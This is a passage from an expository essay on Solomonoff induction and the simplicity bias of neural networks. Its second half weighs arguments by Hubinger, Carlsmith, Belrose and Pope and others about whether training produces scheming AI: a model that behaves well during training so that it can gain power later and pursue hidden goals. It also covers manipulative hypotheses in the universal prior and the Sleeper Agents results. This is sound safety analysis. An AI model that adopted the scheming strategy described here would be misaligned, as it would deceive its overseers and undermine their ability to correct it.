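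Learning from past problems what to expect of the next one is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument also applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues extend this argument to evolution. They consider a population of creatures in which every possible function is equally common and only the creatures that give the right answer survive each day. After three days, the survivors all fit the three examples, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Evolution can learn only if some functions are more common at the start.

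### Measuring what a learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards methods that are accessible to the learner. Information is accessible if the learner can retrieve it with a short string. A person with an internet connection can get the text of *Hamlet* with a one-line command, while someone with no way to find a copy would need to be given the whole text.

To make this exact, they give Solomonoff's universal machine a second input, q, which contains everything the learner can already consult. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when it has access to q and its program comes from coin tosses. Now take any rival predictor with code p. Let M^(p,q)(x) be the same probability when the machine can consult both p and q. For every string x,

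total loss of M^q − total loss of the rival ≤ log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine. The logarithm measures how much information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what q already contains. If access to that code makes the data 1,024 times as probable, the rival can win by at most 10 bits plus the constant.

A machine that can consult p can run it, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives x. Dividing both sides by M^q(x) and taking logarithms proves the bound. Unlike the usual bound for mixtures, this one doesn't get worse just because the rival's code is long. A rival gains no advantage from a billion random bits unrelated to the data, though it could gain a large one from a copy of the test answers.

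Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program with access to q cannot, on average, produce code with much more information about the data than q provides. So an engineer with no extra information can't expect to invent a predictor that does much better than M^q. This result compares M^q with the available alternatives, without assuming that the world is simple or that M^q will predict it well.

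The result holds for log loss but not for every measure of success. If the learner must name the next bit and is scored by its mistakes, a sequence like Putnam's can make M^q wrong every time, even though one of two fixed strategies, always answering 0 or always answering 1, would be right at least half the time. No computer could generate this sequence, because constructing it requires M^q's exact predictions, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would occur naturally. The theorem also doesn't account for running time, which determines what real training can find.

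### Which language counts as simple

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any probability distribution over the sequences of a given length, some universal machine yields a prior with that distribution.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by including the available languages in q. If a learner has a Python interpreter, a program can point to it instead of describing it in full, and the pointer takes only a few bits when there are few languages to choose from. A language invented to favour one hypothesis has to be described in full unless the learner already has it.

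This is a reasonable answer for a person deciding how to predict. Using it to explain a network is harder, because someone has to decide what the network's q contains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could contain common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. But if q contains the trained weights, a good predictor is accessible from the start, so the theorem cannot explain how training found it.

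*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead avoids choosing a single machine by adding a second prior over universal machines. If that prior includes every universal machine, the method yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The choice of language then becomes a choice of how much weight to give each machine.

### Any bias can look like simplicity

Sterkenburg objects that every predictor favours simplicity under a code that matches it. The statement "networks prefer simple functions" is therefore empty unless it specifies a measure of simplicity. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem because they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a test that a network could have failed. Sterkenburg accepts that their finding is "interesting and possibly significant", but does not accept it as evidence of a universal bias.

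Sterkenburg points out a related problem with the claim that networks approximate the universal prior. Any computable method counts as an approximation on a suitable machine. For example, suppose a machine runs one particular network unless its program begins with 1,000 zeros, in which case it acts as an ordinary universal machine. This machine can still run every program, so it is universal. But anyone who approximated its prior by trying all programs of fewer than 1,000 bits would find only the network. A network that preferred complicated rules would also qualify as an approximation.

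The objection defeats the claim of approximation if researchers may choose the machine afterwards. It has much less force if they first fix a small standard machine and state how close the match must be, because an interpreter for the contrived machine would then have to include a description of the network. That could make the interpreter extremely long. These conditions would also make the claim testable, though it would be a claim about one standard machine rather than about universal simplicity.

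### Coverage, brevity and speed

Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor. The ideal learner is reliable because its mixture gives some weight to every hypothesis in its class, and mixtures with very different weights do this too. If a 20-bit rule and a 1,000-bit rule exchange weights, the learner can still eventually learn either one.

However, the exchange changes how fast it learns them. The limit on total loss rises from 20 bits to 1,000 for the first rule and falls from 1,000 to 20 for the second. No mixture can favour long rules throughout, because there are too many of them to share a total weight of 1. Sterkenburg's objection therefore refutes the argument that brevity makes the ideal learner reliable. It doesn't affect the evidence that a bias towards simple functions lowers test error when the target is simple, because that evidence comes from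 trained networks.

By Putnam's theorem, no computable approximation keeps the ideal learner's guarantee of reliability, so the guarantee does not transfer to neural networks. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

The objection rules out universal reliability, but some useful, limited guarantees still hold. A mixture over a limited list of rules still has a loss bound for every rule on the list. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and performs comparably to every predictor that is both short and fast, although its running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length. A trained network doesn't run all programs in parallel, so it would need its own proof.

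### Neth's dilemma

If a computable random process generates the data, then with probability 1 all versions of the ideal learner end up making the same predictions. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can therefore say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. They can also say that it doesn't matter that the ideal is incomputable, because people can use approximations.

Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and it cannot be computed. Its defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge with more data, and that finite approximations can be computed. Neth argued in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that these two replies conflict. As Sterkenburg explains, two finite approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable process. If one includes the true process and the other does not, the first may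 learn it while the second keeps predicting poorly, however much data both receive.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that practical learners inherit a single universal standard. Ebtekar and colleagues rely less on convergence, because their theorem compares the ideal with its rivals on any finite string, but the theorem still concerns the ideal rather than practical learners. The dilemma doesn't affect whether two particular networks both favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Researchers can check this without assuming that the networks' predictions converge.

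### The dispute over Occam bounds

A separate dispute concerns the use of theorems like the Occam bound to support Occam's razor. Herrmann criticised this use in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), and Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied in *The uses and limitations of Occam algorithms* (2025). Louis also worked on the sampling experiments. Sterkenburg suggests that references to Solomonoff induction in papers on networks may be just "decorative prose", a phrase borrowed from the reply.

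The Occam bound holds for any prefix code chosen in advance, even one that assigns its shortest codewords to arbitrary rules. Whether those codewords should go to short programs instead depends on the problems the learner will face.

This limits what the bound can prove about Occam's razor, but Wilson can still use it to explain why a particular compressed network generalises. Ebtekar and colleagues object that arguments from empirical success lead back to the problem of induction. That objection matters to someone who wants to justify induction in general, but less to an engineer who wants to know why a network works on photographs, because measuring how well the labels compress is part of an ordinary scientific explanation.

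### A test based on growth

A single experiment on one size of input cannot show that a bias is universal, because some universal machine will match almost any result. Measuring how the difficulty of learning a rule grows with input size would be more informative, because changing the universal machine can add a constant to the difficulty of every rule but can't account for a gap that keeps growing.

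For example, a program for the parity of n bits needs a short loop and the number n, and encoding n takes about 2 log₂ n bits in a simple prefix code. Going from 8 bits to 128 adds only about 8 bits to the program, while the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form grows from 1,024 literals to about 2 × 10^40.

Researchers could choose several families of rules and a standard programming language in advance, then train networks on larger and larger versions of each rule. For each version, they could add up the extra bits that a network needs while it is still learning, as Marty and colleagues did for colours and shapes. If that total stayed within a constant of program length for every family and several architectures, that would be good evidence for something close to a universal bias. If the gap between the total and program length kept growing for some families, the bias would be particular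 to those networks. Ebtekar and colleagues call for research on how far successful architectures have a nearly universal bias before they see any data.

Results so far suggest that plain networks are not universal learners. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, these networks learned the parity of seven bits but not of 128. A learner using the universal prior would have nearly the same bound on its total loss in both tasks. The failure may come from gradient descent rather than the prior over functions, but either way the trained network does not behave like a universal learner.

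Transformers that write out intermediate steps are a harder case, because with enough steps they can run any program. A fair test would use rules absent from their training text, so that they could not predict well from memory. Even a good result would support only a limited kind of universality, since Putnam's theorem applies to these models too. Wilson's explanation doesn't depend on the outcome, because it requires only that a network's bias suit the data it learns from.

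## Arguments from simplicity to scheming AI

The exact form of a network's simplicity bias matters for AI safety because some writers use it to predict which goals a trained system will have. Their main worry is scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later for other goals. A schemer gives the same answers in training as a model with the intended goal, so the training data can't separate them, and which of them emerges depends on inductive bias.

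In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) compares three kinds of model that fully understand what their trainers want. One has the trainers' goal written into it in full. Another has a pointer to that goal, such as "whatever this person wants", and fills in the details from its knowledge of the world. The third, a schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins for as long as possible, and does what its trainers want so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger assumes training is varied enough to rule out goals that are only roughly right. In the coin experiment, for instance, moving the coin away from the end of the level would expose an agent that only runs to the end.

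### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines the counting argument in the report *Scheming AIs*. It has roughly these steps:

1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the reward is for gold coins, the model must value the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well only as a means to that goal.
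3. There are therefore more possible schemers with high reward than other models with high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each individual model, and Carlsmith doubts that it is. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat. Similarly, factories build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car.

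Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large number of schemer goals. If there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent halves the number of candidates, then 100 steps are enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But a step can do this only if the gradient contains information about which candidates to eliminate. For the parity of 100 hidden bits, it contains almost none. If a schemer's answers are exactly the same as an honest model's, the loss doesn't distinguish them either, and any pressure against scheming must come from something else, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

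Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more persuasive. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all, so he thinks scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. It still depends partly on the number of goals. A model could in principle seek reward because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith takes that possibility less seriously because so few goals lead to it.

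### The simplicity argument

Hubinger treats a model as having three parts: a world model, a search procedure that makes plans, and a goal. The simplicity argument then runs as follows:

1. All models that do well in training need about the same world model and search procedure, so their descriptions differ in length only because of the goal.
2. An honest model's goal must specify or correctly point to what the trainers want, which takes more bits the more complicated their wishes are.
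3. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the trainers want.
4. Training favours models with short descriptions.
5. So if the trainers' wishes are complicated enough, training favours a schemer.

Under a prior that gives each model a probability of 2^(−length), a goal that saves b bits makes the model 2^b times as probable. If the goal saves 10 bits, the factor is 1,024, and Hubinger thinks a modest measure such as combining several models might overcome it. If it saves 10,000 bits, the factor is about 2 × 10^3010, and the training process might need fundamental changes. He guesses that the schemer has an advantage but does not estimate its size.

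Carlsmith questions whether schemers differ from other models only in their goals. A schemer also has to work out that high reward serves its goal and decide when to stop cooperating, and this may take extra weights. He also points out that a common explanation of simplicity bias doesn't extend to goals. A preference for simple rules helps a network predict the world if the world's patterns are simple, but a goal isn't true or false, so the bias would have to carry over from beliefs to goals without improving any prediction.

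### How much is a simpler goal worth?

The result depends on how the bits are counted. Carlsmith distinguishes between the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python and the number of weights the network uses for it. Like Sterkenburg, he warns against using "simple" to mean merely "probable". If simplicity is measured by program length, the invariance theorem allows a change of language to reverse the ranking of two goals when their lengths differ by less than the theorem's constant. A difference of 10 or 50 bits could easily be that small.

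Carlsmith roughly estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each takes about a million weights. A schemer whose goal took a single weight would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer must also understand honesty to imitate it. The relevant quantity is the number of extra weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

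In a toy picture that Carlsmith discusses but doesn't rely on, the model stores its concepts in a numbered database, and its goal is a pointer to one entry. If the intended goal is entry 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming is entry 100, their addresses take 14 and 7 bits in binary. The schemer's address is 7 bits shorter, which makes it 128 times as probable under a prior of 2^(−length). If the database holds 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), no address needs more than 50 bits. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the simplest honest goal might need at most 50 more weights than the simplest schemer goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

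Under a prior of 2^(−length), a saving of 50 bits makes the schemer about 10^15 times as probable, although 50 weights sounds negligible. Whether so small a saving matters depends on how simplicity affects training. A simpler goal might free weights that the model can use to earn more reward, in which case 50 weights hardly matter. But if training favours short descriptions even among models with equal reward, 50 bits could decide which model it produces. Carlsmith finds the effect on reward the more convincing reason to care about simplicity, and he doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to 2^(−length). With a saving this small, the argument needs something close to that assumption.

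Carlsmith notes that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a very strong preference for simple goals should make training on gold coins produce a model with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered during training. He is sceptical of this prediction. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would also favour the intended goal and the goal of getting reward. Such a strong preference for simplicity could also remove a schemer's motive to behave well, since good behaviour won't preserve its current goal if training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones.

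### The same count predicts memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the same form of argument to reach the false conclusion that neural networks should memorise their training data rather than generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises can do almost anything on other inputs, so there are more functions that memorise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, almost all functions that fit those examples get only about one in 20,000 of the other pairs right, yet the network generalised to new pairs.

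The network's architecture doesn't rule out solutions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately searched for such solutions and found many close to the normally trained network in weight space. The normal network scored 98.5% on the test set, and the bad ones scored below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A die is about equally likely to land on each face, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely implies that it should usually come to rest on an edge or a corner. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

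In a comment on the post, Hubinger replied that one should count programs rather than functions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program for the general rule takes 100 bits, while a memorising program takes 200 bits of basic logic plus 50 bits to fix its answers on new inputs. There are 2^50 memorising programs and only one general rule. But if coin tosses choose the program, each memorising program has a probability of 2^(−250), so together they have a probability of 2^(−200). The general rule has a probability of 2^(−100), which is about 10^30 times higher. This count correctly predicts that the learner will generalise.

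The same method can still favour scheming even if the simplest honest model has a shorter description than any individual schemer. Suppose specifying the honest goal takes 60 bits. Specifying that a model has some long-term goal takes 40 bits, and choosing a particular one takes another 30. Each schemer then takes 70 bits and is less probable than the honest model. But if every choice of the last 30 bits gives a schemer, the 2^30 schemers have a combined probability of 2^(−40), about a million times the honest model's 2^(−60).

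The conclusion is very sensitive to these numbers. If only one in 2^25 of the choices gave a goal that actually led to scheming, the schemers' total probability would fall to 2^(−65), and the honest model would be 32 times as probable as all the schemers combined. Hubinger's reply defeats the comparison with memorisation, but it replaces a count of goals with an assumption about how many bits each kind of goal needs, which nobody has measured for a real network.

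Carlsmith answered the objection differently. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob plays golf. Counting venues was a poor way to predict his leisure, but that is little evidence about which restaurant he will choose. Likewise, the fact that networks generalise is evidence against scheming only if its cause also works against scheming. If that cause is a preference for simple functions, the question is again whether schemers are simpler. Hubinger even thinks that the absence of memorisation makes scheming more likely, because scheming is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data.

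Belrose and Pope parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. By the same reasoning, a simplicity bias should favour a network that memorises its training data and gives the same answer to every new input, because a constant answer is very simple. Carlsmith objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant is not simple at all. The objection holds when the network needs extra machinery to tell new inputs from training inputs. The network needed none in the experiment on copying binary numbers, because it always wrote 0 for the last digit.

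### Do arguments about programs apply to networks?

Belrose and Pope see no reason why an argument about Turing machines should transfer to neural networks, and they deny that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction in any meaningful sense. Hubinger accepts that a network's inductive bias isn't purely a preference for short programs. He considers that preference a reasonable first approximation, because networks generalise, and expects that most corrections to it would leave the conclusion unchanged. He asked for a mathematical model that gives a different result. One critic answered that people can point out flaws in a model without having a better one, and that the mathematical notation made informal guesses look more credible than they were. Hubinger said that the mathematics can only show whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true.

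The evidence on networks supports part of each position. The sampling experiments showed a steep preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a uniform count of functions is clearly wrong. But those functions had only seven input bits, and Musat's partial results suggest that random weights don't favour short programs as the universal prior does. In the discussion, Hubinger agreed that one could instead weight functions by the prior of an infinitely wide network, which researchers can calculate, but he said it is hard to connect such a low-level prior to a property like deception.

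Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a goal that can be separated from the rest of it. They see goals as descriptions of behaviour, and expect training to produce many specialised habits rather than a general planner with a replaceable goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating, but it would not start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

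Carlsmith replies that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. A model that plans in this way would be goal-directed enough to scheme. The simplicity argument therefore applies only if training produces such a model, which it may not. Hubinger himself thinks scheming is unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and is more worried about later training.

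### Manipulative hypotheses in the universal prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a more speculative argument that Solomonoff's universal prior itself favours programs that manipulate the people using it. A short program can simulate a universe with very simple laws, and if it runs long enough, intelligent beings may appear in that universe. Some of them might work out that someone is using the universal prior to make decisions, and might want to influence those decisions. They could make the program's output match the real data for a long time, then change it when a false prediction would benefit them. If their program is shorter than the shortest program that predicts the data without manipulation, the universal prior gives it more weight.

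Solomonoff's loss bound does not rule out manipulation. Suppose the honest program is 500 bits long and the manipulative one is 480. As long as both predict correctly, the manipulative program has 2^20 times as much weight, so the learner follows it when it finally gives a false prediction. That mistake adds about 20 bits of log loss and removes the manipulative program from the mixture. The learner's total loss can still be within 500 bits, because the bound limits the number of bad predictions, not the harm one of them does.

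No one knows whether any manipulative program is shorter than the honest one. A manipulative program would have to specify a simulated universe and the place in it where the output appears. No general method can find the length of the shortest honest program for comparison.

Running time is a much stronger objection for real networks. Schmidhuber's speed prior would penalize a simulation of 10^50 steps by the equivalent of 166 bits. It could still favor the simulation if the honest description were long enough. But a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token and can't run 10^50 steps. Belrose and Pope take the argument as a reason not to model deep learning with the universal prior. Carlsmith doubts that such unbounded arguments deserve much weight, if any. Hubinger says his case does not depend on Solomonoff induction. A schemer in a network would be part of the network's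 own reasoning, with no simulated universe around it, so the manipulation argument is at most an analogy.

### Speed, depth and existing concepts

Hubinger regards speed as the one consideration that clearly counts against scheming. A schemer must first work out that it should do what its trainers want for now, which takes extra computation each time, while an honest model can pursue its goal directly. Among arguments based on the finished model's properties, Carlsmith also considers this extra reasoning the main one against schemers, and thinks it matters more than the bits saved by a simpler goal.

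How the two effects compare depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose scheming shortens the description of the goal by 50 bits and increases computation by 1%.

| Way of comparing | Effect of the simpler goal | Effect of the extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 2^(−length) divided by running time | Schemer about 10^15 times as probable | Schemer about 1% less probable |
| Share of a trillion-weight model's resources | Saves one twenty-billionth of the weights | Uses 1% more computation |

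The prior strongly favors the simpler goal. But if training selects only for reward, and resources contribute to reward roughly in proportion to their share, the schemer's extra reasoning matters 200 million times as much as the simplicity of its goal. Knowing that a schemer is simpler but slower is therefore not enough to predict which model training will produce.

Hubinger doubts that developers could use a preference for speed as a safeguard, because it would make models worse. He cites translation experiments in which the smallest network that fit the training data had the worst test performance. But the smallest network also has the fewest weights, so the same result could count against simplicity measured by the number of weights, which makes it weak evidence for choosing between speed and simplicity. Hubinger is more hopeful about a preference for low average computation, which might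 reward a model for writing the shortest chain of thought that solves each problem.

Belrose and Pope give two more reasons to think networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks often behave like combinations of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. The depth argument is weaker for models that write out intermediate steps.

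In the Sleeper Agents experiment, safety training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger called this the strongest evidence so far that training won't remove such reasoning by itself. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models directly. Reasoning that a model developed on its own to serve some other goal might respond differently to training. The experiment also starts with a deceptive model, so it doesn't measure how likely training is to produce one.

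Reusing existing concepts could favour either scheming or non-scheming models. A pretrained model may already represent both honest assistants and deceptive characters, in which case the simpler goal is the one that needs the smaller change to its weights. Reuse may also explain why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but the models in those cases misbehaved openly, so the effect doesn't show that models scheme.

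### Skalse on choosing a measure

Joar Skalse argues that explaining generalisation requires connecting neural networks to a measure of computational complexity. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something close to that. If researchers confirmed this and found the corresponding measure for other architectures, they could reason better about what networks do outside the training distribution, where a schemer would start to behave differently from an honest model.

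Measuring simplicity by circuit size could reverse the conclusion of the simplicity argument, because a circuit needs gates for every step of a schemer's reasoning. Suppose storing 50 extra bits of an honest goal takes about 50 gates, and a schemer's additional reasoning takes 10,000. The schemer would then need a larger circuit even though its program is shorter.

Skalse doesn't think singular learning theory can provide the missing measure. The same function can have a high learning coefficient in one architecture and a low one in another, so the coefficient doesn't show which functions are simple independently of the architecture. Skalse also described a learning machine that satisfies the theory's assumptions but generalises badly.

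The theory can describe a learner's preference for functions with large volumes of weights, but predicting generalisation also requires knowing which functions those are. For example, a network that computes yes-or-no functions of seven bits can be modified to reverse its answers on a fixed, randomly chosen half of the 128 inputs. The volumes stay the same size, so the theory's results still hold, but each volume now gives a different function. Weights that used to give a constant function now give a patternless one, so the learner favours patternless functions and will do badly on simple targets.

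In the same discussion, a commenter called Kolmogorov complexity a misleading guide to networks. Skalse agreed that he had used the term loosely. He claims only that a network's prior mostly correlates with Kolmogorov complexity on typical problems, and he says the idea that real problems tend to have short programs is an assumption about the world. A correlation across typical problems is not enough to rank two goals that differ in complexity by a few dozen bits.

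### A short rule may be hard to find

Neural networks fail to learn some rules with short programs, either because their architecture can't compute them or because gradient descent doesn't find them. So training might never produce a schemer, even if a schemer's goal were the shortest. It might also fail to produce the intended goal. "Do what the instructions mean" may be a short rule for a model that already understands people, but training could still produce a collection of habits that only approximates it.

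Hubinger therefore also considers the case in which the order of learning matters. In his account, a model first learns rough goals that only correlate with what its trainers want, and later learns how its training works. If gradient descent then extends a rough goal from the current task to the distant future, the model has a reason to use everything it knows about its trainers' wishes, and its performance improves at once. By contrast, correcting a pointer to the trainers' wishes could take many small changes. Hubinger compares a model that relies on such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

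This path has the gradual signal that parity lacks, but only if the model understands its training before its rough goals become accurate and can already plan far ahead. If its goals became accurate first, scheming would bring no improvement. Hubinger says his three paths are not the only ones.

The evidence on whether the order matters is mixed. Separate fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT on the same data reached similar scores on familiar examples, but some behaved very differently on new ones. Hubinger, however, cites grokking and the comparison of gradient descent with random sampling as evidence that the order matters little, and he leans slightly towards that view. None of these experiments trained a system that could plan around its own training, so they are only indirect evidence about scheming.

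### Selection and priors together

More recent work treats the reward and the network's bias as separate parts of one prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that training strengthens a motivation to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. The other part of the prediction is an implicit prior, which covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. A motivation here is only a way of predicting behaviour, so the prediction doesn't need a separate goal inside the network. Even "code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" counts as a motivation.

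Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* identifies three kinds of motivation that do about equally well under selection, so which one emerges depends on the implicit prior. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to something else. A kludge is a mixture of other motivations that together produce the same behaviour. A schemer and a fitness-seeker each have a single goal that applies everywhere, and training may reinforce such a goal in more situations than a narrow habit. This simplicity could favour either of them over a kludge, but it is no reason to expect a schemer rather than a fitness-seeker.

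The counting argument comes up again here, since many more goals are compatible with scheming than with seeking influence for its own sake. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that such a count is invalid unless it is based on the network's actual prior, as Belrose and Pope's parody also suggests. Another reader asked whether speed belongs in the prior. If slow reasoning matters only because it lowers the reward, speed is part of selection instead.

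The difference is important because selection accumulates over training and a prior doesn't. Suppose the prior makes a schemer 2^50 times as likely as an honest model, but each update multiplies that ratio by 0.99 because the schemer's extra reasoning slightly lowers its reward. After about 3,450 updates, the two are equally likely. If both always get the same reward, the ratio is still 2^50 after a million updates. Measuring how much reward a schemer loses could therefore be as informative as measuring its description length.

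Even good estimates of both parts would not be enough to determine which motivations an advanced model ends up with. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the approach leaves out reflection and deliberation. A model that reasons at length about its own aims may change them in ways that could not be predicted from the reward or its original bias.
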